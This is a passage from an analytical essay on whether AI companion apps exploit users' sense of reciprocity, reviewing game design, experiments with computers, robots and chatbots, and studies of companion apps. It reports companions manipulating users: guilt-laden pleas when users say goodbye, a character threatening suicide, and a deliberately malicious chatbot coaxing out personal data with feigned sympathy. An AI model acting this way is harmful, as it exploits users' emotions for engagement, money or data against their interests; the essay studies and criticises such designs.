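Many games lost players after Facebook ended notifications from applications. In May, Caoili (2010) reported in *Facebook Games See User Dip As Notification Rules Change* that FarmVille had lost more than 4.4 million monthly players in four weeks, and that 18 of Facebook's 25 most popular games had lost players in April. Zynga told investors that Facebook's restrictions had reduced its number of players. Its average daily users fell from 67 million in the first quarter of 2010 to 48 million in the last. These losses show how much the games depended on notifications, but not how much they depended on obligation, because Facebook had not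 only ended notifications about gifts.

In the first quarter of 2011, Zynga had 62 million daily users, fewer than a year earlier, but its bookings, roughly the value of what it sold in the period, had still risen from $178 million to $287 million. FarmVille itself had record revenue that quarter. Zynga credited new games and new content for the growth. Gifts had helped the company attract a very large number of players, but once it had its paying players, it could apparently sell more to them even as the total number of players fell.

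### When a character does the asking

A game can also pressure players through its own characters, without involving a friend. In *Prevalence and Characteristics of Manipulative Design in Mobile Applications Used by Children*, Radesky, Hiniker and colleagues (2022) looked for such pressure in the apps that 160 American children aged three to five used most on their own devices. Two adults played each of the 133 apps for 10 to 15 minutes and recorded which manipulative designs it contained.

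In 33 apps (24.8%), a character pressed the child to keep playing or disapproved of stopping. In 25 (18.8%), a character or narrator pressed for a purchase. Popular apps were among the worst, so 71% of the children used at least one app with pressure to keep playing, and 66% used at least one with pressure to buy. When a player declined the next level of *My Talking Tom 2*, the cat Tom asked, "Do you want to give up?" A character in *Kick the Buddy* told players on the shop page not to just stand there but to buy something. In *Todo Math*, a character had a large tear in its eye while the app asked the child to sign up for a trial of the paid version.

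Radesky and colleagues counted designs but did not measure whether the children played longer or bought more. Their examples involve very little reciprocity. The characters taunt, plead and look sad, but none reminds the child of an earlier gift. The tear in *Todo Math* is closer to asking for care. The study shows that companies already use characters to put social pressure on children too young to understand much about persuasion.

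More recent research suggests that games still use friendships to sell things, though not necessarily through gifts. In *First Contact with Dark Patterns and Deceptive Designs*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) played 18 popular free games from the Chinese and Japanese app stores as newcomers. They looked for reciprocity among other known social patterns, but found no cases of it among the 29 social cases they counted. Ten were schemes for recruiting friends, and another ten involved unwanted messages or posts in a player's name. One game let players send friends a picture of a costume they had just bought, which linked to the costume's shop page. In another, a popular character taught newcomers to use a lottery for powerful characters and gave them a free try, which left the researchers too optimistic about their chances. The study covered only first sessions, when new players have had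 little time to become indebted to anyone.

In FarmVille, a gift usually came from a real friend, who might be disappointed or stop helping if the player sent nothing back. When a user ignores an AI companion's gift, no friend loses anything, so Liszkiewicz's explanation could apply to companions only if people feel they owe something to the companion itself.

An AI companion gives the gift itself, and can choose its words and timing for each user. FarmVille's notifications arrived whenever a friend sent a gift, and contained little more than the friend's name and what they had sent. A companion can mention a gift just as a user is about to leave. It can also claim that it gave something up to provide the gift, whereas FarmVille players knew that gifts like trees were free to send.

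## Do people feel they owe anything to a machine?

People sometimes return favours to computers and robots, although a machine has no use for them. Whether people feel they owe the machine anything is less certain, because most researchers have recorded what people did and few have asked whether they felt obliged. The clearest results come from experiments with desktop computers in the 1990s and with robots in laboratories. Experiments with language models have mostly concerned personal information and rapport in single conversations with an unfamiliar chatbot, which differ considerably from talking to a companion every night for months.

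### Repaying a helpful computer

Fogg and Nass (1997), in *How Users Reciprocate to Computers*, gave 76 people two seemingly unrelated tasks. In the first, a computer seemed to search the web for information the participant needed. Half the participants got very useful results and half got mediocre ones. In the second, they could compare as many or as few colours on a computer's screen as they liked, supposedly to help it build a palette that matched human perception. Half did this on the computer that had run the search, and half on another, identical one.

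Among participants who had received useful results, those working for the computer that had helped them completed an average of 11.0 comparisons, against 5.9 for those working for a different computer. They also spent longer on the task (104 seconds against 60) and made fewer mistakes. As in Regan's Coke experiment, a better mood can't explain the difference, because both groups had received equally good help. Among participants who had received mediocre results, those working for the same computer made more mistakes than those working for a different one.

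The main test compared only 38 people, and the published statistics look wrong. The t-value of 14.6 printed for the number of comparisons would put the two groups almost five standard deviations apart, which is implausibly large for a social effect. If 14.6 is an F-value printed under the wrong heading, the gap is about 1.2 standard deviations, which is still large. Participants may also have thought that a computer that searched well would make better use of their answers. According to a later account of the experiment, they did not say they felt indebted to the computer.

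Fogg and Nass suggested that designers might be able to evoke reciprocity through how they describe the work a system already does, without making it do anything extra for its users. A companion does something similar when it presents a paid conversation as a kindness to the user.

Moon (2000), in *Intimate Exchanges*, tested whether people reciprocate a computer's confidences instead of its favours. *Disclosure decisions*, a later paper on the same subject, gives an example of her method. The computer displayed a message saying that it could run at up to 266 MHz but "rarely gets used to its full potential" because most users never needed such speeds. Then it asked, "What has been your biggest disappointment in life?" People revealed more about themselves when statements like this came before the questions than when the questions appeared alone. Moon also found that the order of the questions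 mattered, and that exchanging intimate information could affect how consumers behaved in later interactions.

The computer's statements about its processor may have made people feel slightly indebted, or they may just have shown people how frank to be. Nobody could mistake these statements for a human secret. An AI companion's invented story about its childhood is less honest, but it sounds more like something a person would confide.

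### Robots that give first

In a 2016 experiment, a robot played a trivia game as the participant's teammate and gave either correct or incorrect answers. It then asked the participant aloud for a favour, which was to spend 15 minutes on a pattern-recognition task. The request was accepted by 60% of participants whose robot had answered correctly and 33% of those whose robot had answered incorrectly. People who found the robot warmer, more competent or more trustworthy were no more likely to agree, and results were similar with a computer agent.

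The comparison was with a robot that had failed to help, so some of the gap may come from people refusing to help a useless teammate. Fogg and Nass had also seen people retaliate this way.

In *Can a Robot Bribe a Human?*, Sandoval, Brandstetter and colleagues (2016) tested a more dubious gift. Sixty people in New Zealand played 20 rounds of rock, paper, scissors against a small humanoid robot and earned 50 cents for each win. For half of them, the researchers programmed the robot to change its hand in about five rounds so that it lost, which raised those players' earnings by 20 to 25%. Afterwards the robot asked everyone to describe icons for its database, a deliberately dull task that they could stop whenever they wanted.

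Only three people refused, but participants described an average of 5.5 icons for the bribing robot and 10.1 for the honest one, even though they liked the bribing robot slightly more. They described the fewest, 3.7 on average, when the robot said "I need your help later" as it gave a round away, compared with about seven when it said "Enjoy the extra money" instead. Similarly, people in the online game gave less back after reading "you totally owe me now".

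The bribing robot may have looked faulty because it broke game rules that the researchers had stressed, so the result does not show that gifts from robots backfire. Of the 30 people who played it, 11 mentioned its odd behaviour in a questionnaire. Five were confused by it, two were disappointed, two thought it kind, and only two wrote about an obligation to reciprocate.

Some people who get help from a machine go on to help someone else. In *Toward Promoting Prosocial Interactions between Humans with Autonomous Agents*, Hu, Mehrotra and colleagues (2025) had 401 people play an online game in which players collected tokens and could get trapped until another player freed them. Help from a robot encouraged people to help other players later. The researchers suggest that the robot's example may have made people notice that they could help, in which case they could have done so without feeling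 indebted.

Hu and colleagues also describe earlier experiments in which people trusted a machine partner as much as a human one but took more advantage of it when it cooperated. *Behavioural Sociology of Humans and Machines* (2026), a review of cooperation research, calls people's tendency to cooperate less with machines the "machine penalty". It treats responding to a partner's actions and feeling obliged to reciprocate as separate parts of cooperation. Someone can copy a machine's friendly moves out of self-interest, without thinking they owe the machine anything.

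### Has the effect worn off?

Nass and his colleagues explained such results with a theory called Computers Are Social Actors. They argued that human brains evolved when only living things behaved socially, so people respond automatically to social signals from a computer, no matter how much experience they have with computers. If they are right, the results from the 1990s should still hold.

Heyselaar (2023), in *The CASA theory no longer applies to desktop computers*, repeated the 1994 experiment on which the theory is based. A computer tutored participants, tested them, and praised its own teaching. Participants then rated the computer, either on that machine or on an identical one in another room. In the original, with ten people in each group, the average rating was 5.6 on the same computer and 4.5 on the other, as if people were being polite to the computer that had taught them. In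 the repeat, with 132 participants, the average was 5.7 on both.

Heyselaar argues that people treat a technology socially only while it is new. Few homes had internet access in the early 1990s, and a computer that commented on its own performance was a curiosity. She points to a study in which people talked to a chatbot for three weeks and rated it less likeable and their relationship less intimate each time. If novelty explains the older results, users' sense of owing a companion anything should fade too.

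But Heyselaar's sorting of past studies into new and old technology is not very convincing. She counts a voice-activated navigation system in 2005 as novel and a text chatbot in 2003 as no longer novel. The original study also had few participants, so its result may have been a fluke, in which case there is no decline to explain. Heyselaar notes that participants today may have been polite on both computers because they assumed the two shared data. She also repeated only the experiment on politeness, not the one on returned favours.

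The computer in both versions also never used the word "I" or suggested that it had feelings, whereas companions constantly do both. *Linguistic perspective-taking in verbal communication with LLMs* accepts the failed replication but predicts that people will still respond socially to language models, because the technology is still emerging and gives richer social signals than a desktop computer. *One size fits all?* is more sceptical about robots, which its participants treated less considerately than humans. It suggests that this may be because robots are no longer new. The failed replication is therefore a good reason to doubt that people automatically treat every machine socially, but it is weak evidence about companions.

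### What a friendly chatbot gets people to reveal

In *Malicious LLM-Based Conversational AI Makes Users Reveal Personal Information*, Zhan, Carrillo and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 502 people to one of twelve chatbots, each combining one of four strategies with one of three openly available language models. Almost all the participants (95.5%) had already used ChatGPT. They thought the study was about their experience of the chatbot, and learned its real purpose afterwards.

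One chatbot simply talked to people, a second openly asked for personal details, and a third dealt with the user's request first and then asked. The reciprocal chatbot did the same but also offered sympathy and support, told short stories about other people's experiences, and assured users of confidentiality. The researchers counted the personal details in each conversation. They also checked some participants' details against recruitment records and found that 40 people had given false ones.

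| Strategy | Personal details obtained | How users judged it | People found giving false details |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary conversation | Almost none | Trusted | 3 |
| Asking directly | Most | Riskier, less trusted | 16 |
| Helping first, then asking | About as many as asking directly | Riskier, less trusted than the ordinary one | 17 |
| Reciprocal | More than the ordinary one, fewer than the other two | Least risky of the three that asked, as trusted as the ordinary one | 4 |

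Zhan and colleagues call reciprocity the clear winner, which is fair if the aim is to get true answers without arousing suspicion. But the reciprocal chatbot obtained fewer details than the two blunter ones, although all three asked for them about equally often. None of its users reported any discomfort, whereas users found the questions uncomfortable in 33.6% of conversations with the direct chatbot and 19% of those with the one that helped first.

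It is unclear how much of this was due to reciprocity. Users praised the chatbot's tone and the relevance of its questions, either of which could have made them comfortable without making them feel they owed it anything. The stories came closest to an exchange of confidences, but a few users called them "inauthentic" or "unnecessary", and they were about other people rather than the chatbot itself. The experiment therefore doesn't settle what would happen if a companion told an invented secret about itself and asked for one in return.

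The chatbot that helped before asking is arguably a better test of whether people return favours, and it obtained no more than the chatbot that asked outright. This is only weak evidence that help from a chatbot creates little obligation, because 54.1% of the direct chatbots also helped before asking, without being instructed to, which made the two strategies too similar for a clean comparison.

Zhan and colleagues also tried a form that invited people to share personal data in exchange for a more personalised chat. Only 24% shared any, compared with more than 90% of those who talked to one of the three chatbots that asked for it. Asking in conversation apparently mattered more than what the chatbot gave first. The largest of the three models also obtained more data than the smaller ones, so companions built on today's much stronger models might well obtain even more.

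### When the chatbot confides

*Dynamic In-Group Persona Generation for Enhancing Human-AI Rapport* (Oh, Jung and colleagues, 2026) describes a study of self-disclosure by chatbots. The researchers recruited 210 people to discuss a career worry with a chatbot, and analysed the answers of 170. One version of the chatbot said nothing about itself, and another made brief remarks such as "I've felt that too". A third had an invented life story in which it had faced a similar problem and dealt with it. Users felt the least rapport with the first version and the most with the third.

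People in the third group picked their chatbot's character from five profiles, and having that choice may account for part of the benefit. The questionnaire covered rapport and enjoyment, but not whether users felt they should confide something in return.

Pineda, Mishra and colleagues (2026), in *From Small Talk to Rapport*, found the opposite with an industrial robot arm. Fifty people sorted pipe fittings beside the arm for about 17 minutes while it made small talk through a language model. With half of them, it repeatedly mentioned invented experiences of its own. These participants disclosed less than the others and rated the teamwork lower. A robot arm with a personal history may have seemed absurd to them, and a companion with a face, a name and a backstory is less likely to seem so.

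*Uncanny Valley in Conversation?* reports mixed findings on machine self-disclosure. In some experiments it encouraged users to share deeper thoughts over time, but in others even deep, reciprocal self-disclosure failed to create intimacy. Oh and colleagues conclude from a review of earlier work that self-disclosure helps when it is relevant and seems appropriate.

People's sense of obligation may also depend on whether they know they are talking to an AI. In *AI outperforms humans in establishing interpersonal closeness in emotionally engaging interactions*, AI-generated replies contained more self-disclosure than human ones, and people felt somewhat closer to partners who disclosed more. But the AI created more closeness than humans only when the researchers labelled its replies as human. Telling users that a companion is an AI might therefore weaken the effect of its self-disclosure. However,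 closeness is not the same as obligation, and the notice may matter less to users who have talked with a companion for months.

*The Rise of AI Companions* (2025) suggests that users of real companions often reveal sensitive things because they feel anonymous and safe from judgement, without the mutual exchange usual between people. So when a user tells a companion a secret after hearing one, the companion's secret may have had little influence. The paper also found that using AI for companionship was associated with lower well-being, especially among users who disclosed more, although unhappy people may simply confide more.

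### What people think an AI partner is due

In *Relational Norms for Human-AI Interaction*, Reinecke, Kappes and colleagues asked 432 American adults about norms instead of testing their behaviour. The survey covered seven relationships, including close friends and long-term romantic partners. Some people read about two humans, and others about a human and a superintelligent AI ten years in the future. They rated how far each party should follow four kinds of norm: care, hierarchy, "mating" (romance and sex), and transaction (which includes reciprocity and exchange).

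Respondents tended to resist applying norms of care and mating to relationships with an AI. Care here means support that doesn't depend on getting anything back, as people expect between close friends. Respondents also thought humans should keep at least equal authority in nearly every relationship. But for norms of transaction between romantic partners, their answers were similar whether the partner was human or an AI. The largest gap between the two sets of answers was 0.15 on a scale from 0 (identical) to 1 (no overlap).

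The gap measures how much the answers differ, not whether respondents approved. Similar answers could mean that people would allow an AI partner to expect something back, or that they reject keeping track of who owes what in both kinds of romance. An opinion about a hypothetical superintelligence is also poor evidence about whether someone feels guilty when they close an app.

People may also see less at stake in returning a machine's favours. *The Benefits of Prosociality towards AI Agents* (2025) suggests that people who help another person hope to be liked for it, but may not expect this with an AI agent, which stays friendly whether or not they help. The researchers offered this to explain their results but did not test it. This explanation fits Blau's view that people return favours largely to keep receiving benefits.

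### Time and money

Operators would most like users to reciprocate with time and money, which researchers have tested least. Fogg and Nass's participants spent 44 seconds longer comparing colours for a computer that had helped them, and people in the trivia experiment agreed to give up 15 minutes. Comparing colours is dull, so the extra time probably reflected some wish to help. Time with a companion is harder to interpret. A user who stays after a reminder of last night's support may be returning the favour, feeling sorry for the character, or just wanting to go on talking.

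The most direct evidence about money comes from *Understanding reciprocity in human–robot interactions through completion of a pregiving favor* (Moberg, Downs and colleagues, 2024). The experiment was much like Regan's, with a humanoid robot called Pepper in place of his assistant. Pepper did a favour for some of the 72 participants and later asked them all to buy raffle tickets. Those who had received the favour were more likely to buy. But refusing a robot face to face is more awkward than refusing an app. In two student experiments where people exchanged points, participants returned significantly less to a robot than to a human, and a favour beforehand did not significantly change what they sent.

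The evidence that people return a machine's favours is strongest for effort, as a machine's help has led people to do more work for it. The evidence for information is mixed. People reveal more to computers and chatbots under some conditions, but the experiments with language models haven't separated the effect of reciprocity from the effects of sympathy and good conversation. The evidence for money depends on a small experiment with a robot. There seems to be no published experiment in which an AI companion does its regular users a favour and then asks them to stay longer or pay in return.

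Such an experiment would have to give every user the request but only some of them the favour beforehand, and mention the favour in only some of the requests. It would also help to have a different character make the request to some of the users who received the favour, as Fogg and Nass did with a second computer. If users were just as generous towards that character, the favour probably put them in a good mood rather than making them feel indebted.

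## What do companion apps do that could make users feel indebted?

Researchers have documented current companion apps giving users coins, imaginary presents and made-up secrets, and asking them for time, affection and money. It is much harder to find clear cases of a companion citing a past gift as a reason for the user to give something back. Companions more often say that they need the user, which appeals to sympathy rather than a sense of debt.

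Most of the examples come from two studies. Rauh and colleagues used a walk-through, in which one researcher follows a fixed script through every part of an app while recording the screen. They chose five apps from a list of more than 130, taking those with the most users among the apps built around simulated relationships with customisable characters. Two researchers independently marked each recording for dark patterns and for signs that the app presented its character as human, then compared notes. The team also left each app unused for 4 hours and then for 25 to see what notifications it sent.

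Across the five apps, they counted 276 dark patterns, most of them unrelated to reciprocity. Eighty-seven of the 276 involved missing or misleading information, 100 involved skewed choices such as a large "subscribe" button beside a tiny "X", and 89 fitted neither description. They counted designs whether or not the maker intended harm, whereas Zagal and colleagues' definition for games requires intent.

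In the other study, *Breaking Up is Hard to Do*, Chen and Hiniker (2026) interviewed 16 young adults from seven countries who were or had been in a romantic relationship with an AI companion. Some used companion apps, and others used a general chatbot such as ChatGPT. Thirteen also shared extracts from their chats. The researchers found participants through Reddit, RedNote and Discord, and approached some who had already posted about their experiences, so the participants may be more involved with their companions than most users. But many had months of experience with a companion, whereas Rauh and colleagues saw only what a newcomer sees.

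### Presents and free coins

A companion can give a present by describing one. One of the women Chen and Hiniker interviewed had a boyfriend on Character.AI who would "come home with earrings, a pair of shoes, or other little gifts". Another Character.AI user's companion remembered her birthday and their anniversary and prepared small surprises. *AI Companion App Replika Faces FTC Complaint* (Chow, 2025) cites a 2023 study in which Replika's companions gave presents and brought up confessing love early on, and users became attached in as little as two weeks.

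Imaginary earrings probably don't make users feel very indebted. How indebted people feel depends mainly on what the giver gave up, and the giver gives up nothing to provide these earrings, which are no use to anyone. Even FarmVille's free trees were useful in the game. Chen and Hiniker say these presents blur the line between fantasy and real life, and the women may have valued them mainly as signs of affection.

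In-app currency is more useful to the user, and the apps' purpose in giving it away is clearer. Three apps gave users coins for opening them each day. One of them, Linky, put the reward on its subscription screen, so anyone who collected the coins was likely to see the subscription offers too. This comes close to the invented case of the necklace and the shop (D), except that the gift is a few coins. Linky and Paradot also gave coins to users who turned on notifications. Those coins are closer to a payment than a gift, because the app sets the terms in advance and the user owes nothing afterwards.

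### Invented confidences

Replika keeps a "diary" for its character. In November 2025, Rauh and colleagues found that its entries described what the character had done and thought "while living in their world" when the user was away. Some entries seemed to steer users towards particular topics and encourage them to reveal more about themselves. According to Chen and Hiniker, Nika AI's companion also writes a journal entry about a conversation once it passes fifty exchanges, and describes how it felt. Users who talk for long enough therefore receive a personal disclosure, but they may not know that a message count triggered it.

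Companions also confide in users. A 20-year-old man who used Kindroid and Xoul told Chen and Hiniker that when he complained about his family's attitude to his autism, his companion said its own family had "seemed to hate the fact that I was autistic". He felt that he and the companion could relate to each other. He considered the $40 he paid well spent because the conversations helped his mental health, and did not say that he owed the companion anything for its story.

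At least in the first few days, companion characters tell users fairly few stories about their own past and more often claim to have feelings. Rauh and colleagues marked 171 places where an app presented its character as human. Sixty-one involved inner states such as emotions or desires, and 46 involved physical actions, such as suggesting a walk together. Only 11 referred to a personal past, and ten of those were in Paradot and Replika.

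### Levels, shops and thanks

Replika, Linky and Paradot also gave the relationship a level. Certain actions raised it, and higher levels unlocked features such as more "intimacy" with the character. Paradot awarded "relationship points" and sometimes raised the level without explaining why. Nomi had no levels, games or shop, so a companion app can evidently attract many users without them.

A relationship level records how far a user has progressed with a character, and a user who leaves loses it. This could keep people in an app because they don't want to waste the effort they have already put in, even if they don't feel they owe the character anything. Levels become relevant to reciprocity when a user's presents raise the level or get something from the character in return.

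The undated App Store listing for *AI Chat Girlfriend* describes a relationship with six stages, from "Stranger" to "Soulmate", in which "the closer you get, the more she opens up to you". Under the heading "Gifts & Love", it invites users to "send your girlfriend gifts, grow closer and watch her open up to you". The app sells subscriptions and one-off packs for $0.99 to $19.99, including a "Mega Coin Pack", but the listing does not give the price of a gift.

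Here the user gives first and the companion shares secrets in return. Because the listing promises this in advance, the exchange looks like a sale of the companion's secrets. But during a conversation, someone who has bought flowers for a character and then hears about its fears may take this as a sign of trust and feel that they should confide something too.

The two researchers marking each app disagreed about whether 11 of the 89 designs that fitted no existing category were dark patterns, twice the average rate of disagreement. One of these designs was a chat message in which a character thanked the user after a purchase. Replika's avatar similarly reacts happily when users buy things for it, and it appears behind the subscription screens.

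Their disagreement is understandable. Nobody minds when shopkeepers thank customers for paying them, but a character's thanks suggest that it benefited from money that went to the operator. The thanks also reward spending with affection. They are still not an appeal to reciprocity, because they acknowledge what the user has given and ask for nothing. They would become one if the character added that it had been thinking about how to repay the user and had noticed a nice pair of boots in the shop.

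### Companions that need looking after

Many of the companions in Chen and Hiniker's study claimed to have needs. A 20-year-old woman told her companion on the app Maoxiang every morning that she loved him. He kept asking whether she meant it or was only there because he "fulfilled some need" of hers. She kept swearing that she meant it, but he would not believe her. When a man complained to his ChatGPT companion that he was tired of studying, it replied that it had begun to wonder whether he would stop talking to it once his life improved. He immediately asked what was worrying it.

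Chen and Hiniker report that their participants found such pleas effective and felt obliged to look after their companions. The Maoxiang user thought her companion might need company more than she did, because he could feel "alive" only when they talked. She also suspected that the platform sent his unprompted messages partly to get her to chat. Like the decision makers in Malmendier and Schmidt's experiment, she recognised an attempt to influence her and responded anyway.

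Most of these pleas are for care, not for the return of a favour. The Maoxiang companion's question is an exception because it is an appeal to reciprocity, though a vague one. By asking the user whether she was there only for what he provided, he implied that she was taking without giving, and she could disprove that only by giving more.

In *Defining Relationship-Based Deceptive Patterns*, Hiniker, Chen and colleagues (2026) propose the term "relationship-based deceptive patterns" for interface designs like these, which exploit people's impulse to build and maintain relationships so that they act in the product's interests and against their own. The category includes some designs older than today's chatbots, such as characters in children's apps that press children to keep playing.

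They describe seven of these patterns:

- baiting users into arguments
- isolating them from other people
- manufacturing intimacy
- endlessly coaxing them to continue
- soliciting care
- offering excessive validation
- gaslighting, or making users doubt their own judgement.

The list draws on interviews with people in romantic relationships with AI, the complete ChatGPT histories of 85 teenagers and young adults, and a researcher's test conversations with Character.AI personas. Several interview examples match Chen and Hiniker's so closely that they probably come from the same people. The two papers should therefore not count as independent evidence.

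Some of the requests for care in the chats that Hiniker and colleagues collected were extreme. Chatbots asked users to do chores to earn money for them, or to change schools to be closer to them. One user's companion would interrupt a cheerful conversation with "Don't abandon me" or "Please don't forget me". Sometimes the user comforted her. Other times the user pressed a button to replace the message with a new one, but then felt bad for having "erased or ignored what she said".

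Hiniker and colleagues point out that operators can make money from a user's sympathy for a chatbot by selling presents, clothes and homes for it, or by charging for the conversation that would comfort it. They attribute the effect of a chatbot's requests for care to empathy and altruism. They mention reciprocity when discussing coaxing, where a chatbot ends every message with a question and the user feels they should answer. This is reciprocity in Banks's sense of taking turns, and it involves no debt.

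A companion can also make a user work to repair the relationship. When a 23-year-old woman argued with her AI boyfriend on the app BIMOBIMO, he would angrily block her and she had to win him back. The app allowed a fixed number of free messages a day. Arguments used them up quickly, she told Chen and Hiniker, "and then you have to pay for more". The operator earned money from these arguments, though her account doesn't establish that they were intended to sell messages.

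### When the user says goodbye

A companion can ask for more time when a user says goodbye. In November 2025, Rauh and colleagues told each of their five companions that they were going to unsubscribe and delete the app. The Nomi companion replied "please don't go!" and said it would miss them deeply. The Linky companion asked why they would do that, and the Paradot companion sent only a picture of its character with a blank expression. A former Replika user told Chen and Hiniker that her companion's farewell made her "second-guess everything" about deleting it.

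*Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* contains the largest study of these replies. The researchers first found that users said goodbye in 11.5% of conversations on Flourish, a wellness app, and 23.2% on Cleverbot, an older chatbot. The rate rose above half in the longest conversations, so goodbyes tend to come from the most engaged users.

The researchers then tested six popular companion apps. OpenAI's GPT-4o played the user, exchanged four messages with a companion and sent a goodbye such as "I think I'll log off now". The researchers collected 1,200 replies, 200 from each app, and two of the researchers judged whether each reply was emotionally manipulative. The goodbyes came from a model, not human users, although the paper's abstract calls them "real farewells".

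The share of manipulative replies was 59% for PolyBuzz, 57% for Talkie, 31% for Replika, 26.5% for Character.ai and 13.5% for Chai. Together, these five apps gave 374 manipulative replies out of 1,000 (37.4%). Flourish, which belongs to a public benefit corporation, gave none, and including it lowers the overall rate to 31%.

One version of the abstract gives the figure as 43% and another as 37%. The counts for the individual apps support 37%. The 43% figure may be an average that excludes Chai as well as Flourish, since the other four apps produced 347 manipulative replies out of 800, or 43.4%.

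The researchers sorted the manipulative replies into six tactics and tested five of them in experiments with American adults. The abstract gives 3,300 as the number of participants, but the final samples add up to 3,458. In the first experiment, 1,161 people chatted for 15 minutes with a companion called Jessie and then had to say goodbye. Jessie answered with either a plain farewell or one of the five tactics, and people could leave at once or stay for up to ten more minutes. In a separate experiment, 1,137 people read a short exchange that ended with one of the same tactics and rated the fictional company behind it.

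| Companion's reply | Share of manipulative replies in the apps | Messages people sent after the goodbye | Intention to stop using the app (0 to 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain farewell | – | 0.23 | 46 |
| Hints at something the user will miss | 16% | 3.60 | 43 |
| Holds the user back physically, in words | 13% | 1.59 | 74 |
| Presses the user for an answer | 20% | 1.46 | 60 |
| Complains that the user is leaving too soon | 34% | 0.98 | 48 |
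| Says that leaving will hurt it | 21% | 0.93 | 70 |
| Ignores the goodbye | 3% | not tested | not tested |

(The shares add up to more than 100%, presumably because some replies used two tactics.)

All five tactics kept people in the conversation longer than a plain farewell did. The most effective was "before you go, I want to say one more thing". The paper reports that engagement rose up to 14-fold, although its averages for messages sent imply nearly 16-fold. The increase was less dramatic in absolute terms, as people who got the "one more thing" message stayed an average of 98 seconds after their goodbye, compared with 16 seconds for those who got a plain farewell.

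The researchers also asked people how they had felt and tested which feelings could account for the extra activity. Curiosity explained why people stayed after the hint. For every tactic, anger explained some of the extra messages and words but not the extra time, which suggests that annoyed people sent a quick retort and left. Enjoyment and guilt did not explain any of the extra activity.

The result for guilt matters most here because, of these tactics, guilt is the closest to an appeal to reciprocity. The reply that leaving would hurt the companion read "I exist solely for you, remember? Please don't leave, I need you!" It presents the companion's devotion as something the user is betraying, though it mentions no gift or favour. It kept people for 42 seconds, the shortest time of the five tactics, and guilt did not account for any of that. The researchers had doubted that it would, since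 people mostly feel guilty towards those they are close to, and these participants had known Jessie for 15 minutes. The result might well be different with a companion that someone has talked to every night for months. A further experiment with 1,160 people found that the hint worked equally well after 5 and 15 minutes of conversation, but it did not test the appeal to guilt.

Politeness may have played a larger part than guilt. The researchers read 250 conversations in which people had answered a manipulative reply. About three-quarters repeated that they were leaving, and 43% were polite about it. Among those told that leaving would hurt the companion, 54% were polite. After repeated pleas, one person assured the chatbot, "You have been more than enough". People can be polite without feeling indebted, but their politeness gives the companion another chance to speak.

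People who read the neediest or most forceful appeals were more inclined to stop using the app, warn others about it and think the company deserved to be sued. People also rated the hint as more manipulative than a plain farewell, but it didn't make them more likely to react in these ways. The response to the open appeals resembles Adams and Miller's finding that people gave less to a partner who told them they owed him. An operator that wants to keep users therefore has a good commercial reason to avoid open pleading, but much less reason to avoid hinting. However, people were only saying what they would do about an imaginary company, and users who are fond of a companion may be more forgiving.

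### The complaint about Replika

In January 2025, three advocacy groups asked the FTC to investigate Luka, the company behind Replika. Tech Justice Law Project's *TJLP, Young People's Alliance, and Encode File FTC Complaint* summarises their allegations that Luka advertised benefits it could not prove, used testimonials from people who did not exist, and designed Replika to make users emotionally dependent. Encode, one of the three, called the app "engineered to exploit users for their time, money, and personal data".

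According to Chow's TIME report on the complaint, the groups alleged that Replika companions sent users blurred "romantic" pictures, and that tapping one opened an invitation to buy the premium version. They also alleged that companions suggested upgrading during especially emotional or sexually charged parts of a conversation.

If the first allegation is accurate, the picture looks like a present, but the user has to pay to see it. It probably works more through curiosity than a sense of debt, like the hint in the farewell experiments. The second allegation is closer to an appeal to reciprocity, at least when the companion has just comforted the user, because people tend to grant requests soon after receiving a benefit. Neither allegation includes a claim that the companion mentioned what it had done for the user.

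Replika did not respond to TIME's requests for comment. A few months earlier, when its companions were criticized for other things they had said, its founder Eugenia Kuyda told the *Washington Post* that "you just can't account for every single possible thing that people say in chat". That is a reasonable explanation for a strange remark, but it would not explain a button that leads from a picture to a payment page.

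### Who wrote the message?

A companion's words and features can come from the operator, another user or the language model. The operator deliberately builds the diary, the levels, the daily coins, the shop and the limit on free messages, although its designers may not have been thinking about reciprocity.

On some apps, users create characters for others to talk to. The Character.AI boyfriend who brought home earrings was created by another user, who based him on a character in a novel who had a mental illness. The woman had not read the book, so she did not know about the illness. He became possessive, and when she tried to leave him he threatened to kill himself. Character.AI's staff probably did not write any of that, though they decided which characters the service would allow. In the study of farewells, some of the pleading on PolyBuzz, Talkie and Character.AI may also reflect how users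 had written the characters, because the researchers picked popular ones at random.

A model can also produce such messages without being specifically instructed to. A woman in Chen and Hiniker's study asked Claude, Anthropic's general-purpose chatbot, for an essay, and it added an acknowledgement thanking its "human partner". When she asked what that meant, Claude asked whether she would be willing to be that partner, and she began a relationship with it. Probably nobody at Anthropic planned this. Hiniker and colleagues warn that training a model to increase revenue or engagement could make it clingy even if nobody asks for that.

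Outsiders often cannot tell these causes apart. Rauh and colleagues marked 171 human-like touches, attributing 67 to the interface and 84 to text the model had generated, and could not decide about the other 20. The researchers who studied farewells also leave open whether the manipulative replies came from developers' instructions or from training. They think Flourish gave no such replies because of its focus on wellbeing. This is plausible, but one app is weak evidence. Flourish does at least show that a companion can let users leave without manipulating them.

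### What outsiders cannot see

Companion companies can test their designs on users far more easily than academics can. A company could send half its users a present before showing them the shop, and know within days whether that half spent more than the rest. Public research does not show whether any of them has done this. The FTC may know more from the inquiry it began in September 2025, which Frankfurt Kurnit's *FTC Launches Inquiry Into AI Chatbots Acting as Companions* describes.

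There are also no good public figures for how much users spend after receiving a present, or for how many apps use each design. Rauh and colleagues examined only five of several hundred apps, too few to provide these figures, and they chose the most popular ones. Popular apps may have more elaborate features than small ones, or they may be more careful because journalists and regulators watch them.

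A researcher who opens an app for the first time can see the shop and the daily coins but could easily miss appeals to reciprocity, because the companion has not yet done anything for them that it could bring up. Finding out whether companions ask users to return favours would require complete chat histories from long-term users and records of what they bought and when. Chen and Hiniker's participants chose which extracts to share, and the farewell study ended each conversation after a few messages.

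## Is it manipulation when a companion calls in a favour?

When a friend who drove you to hospital last month asks for help moving house, they are calling in a favour you probably owe. A similar reminder from an AI companion is tactless at worst if users owe it something too. If they don't, the reminder works only because they mistakenly believe they do, which is close to what many philosophers mean by manipulation.

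By the usual standards, users of present-day companions owe the character nothing, and paying users have already given the operator what they owe. That makes some, but not all, appeals to reciprocity manipulative, and the main accounts of manipulation classify several of the six test cases differently. Philosophers developed most of these ideas by thinking about people, so applying them to companions takes some judgement.

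### What creates a debt

In *On Benefits* (*Seneca's Essays Volume III*), the Roman philosopher Seneca argued that a gift obliges us only because of the goodwill behind it. He described a lion in the amphitheatre that recognised one of the beast-fighters as its old keeper and protected him from the other animals. Seneca denied that the lion had given the man a benefit, because it had not intended to.

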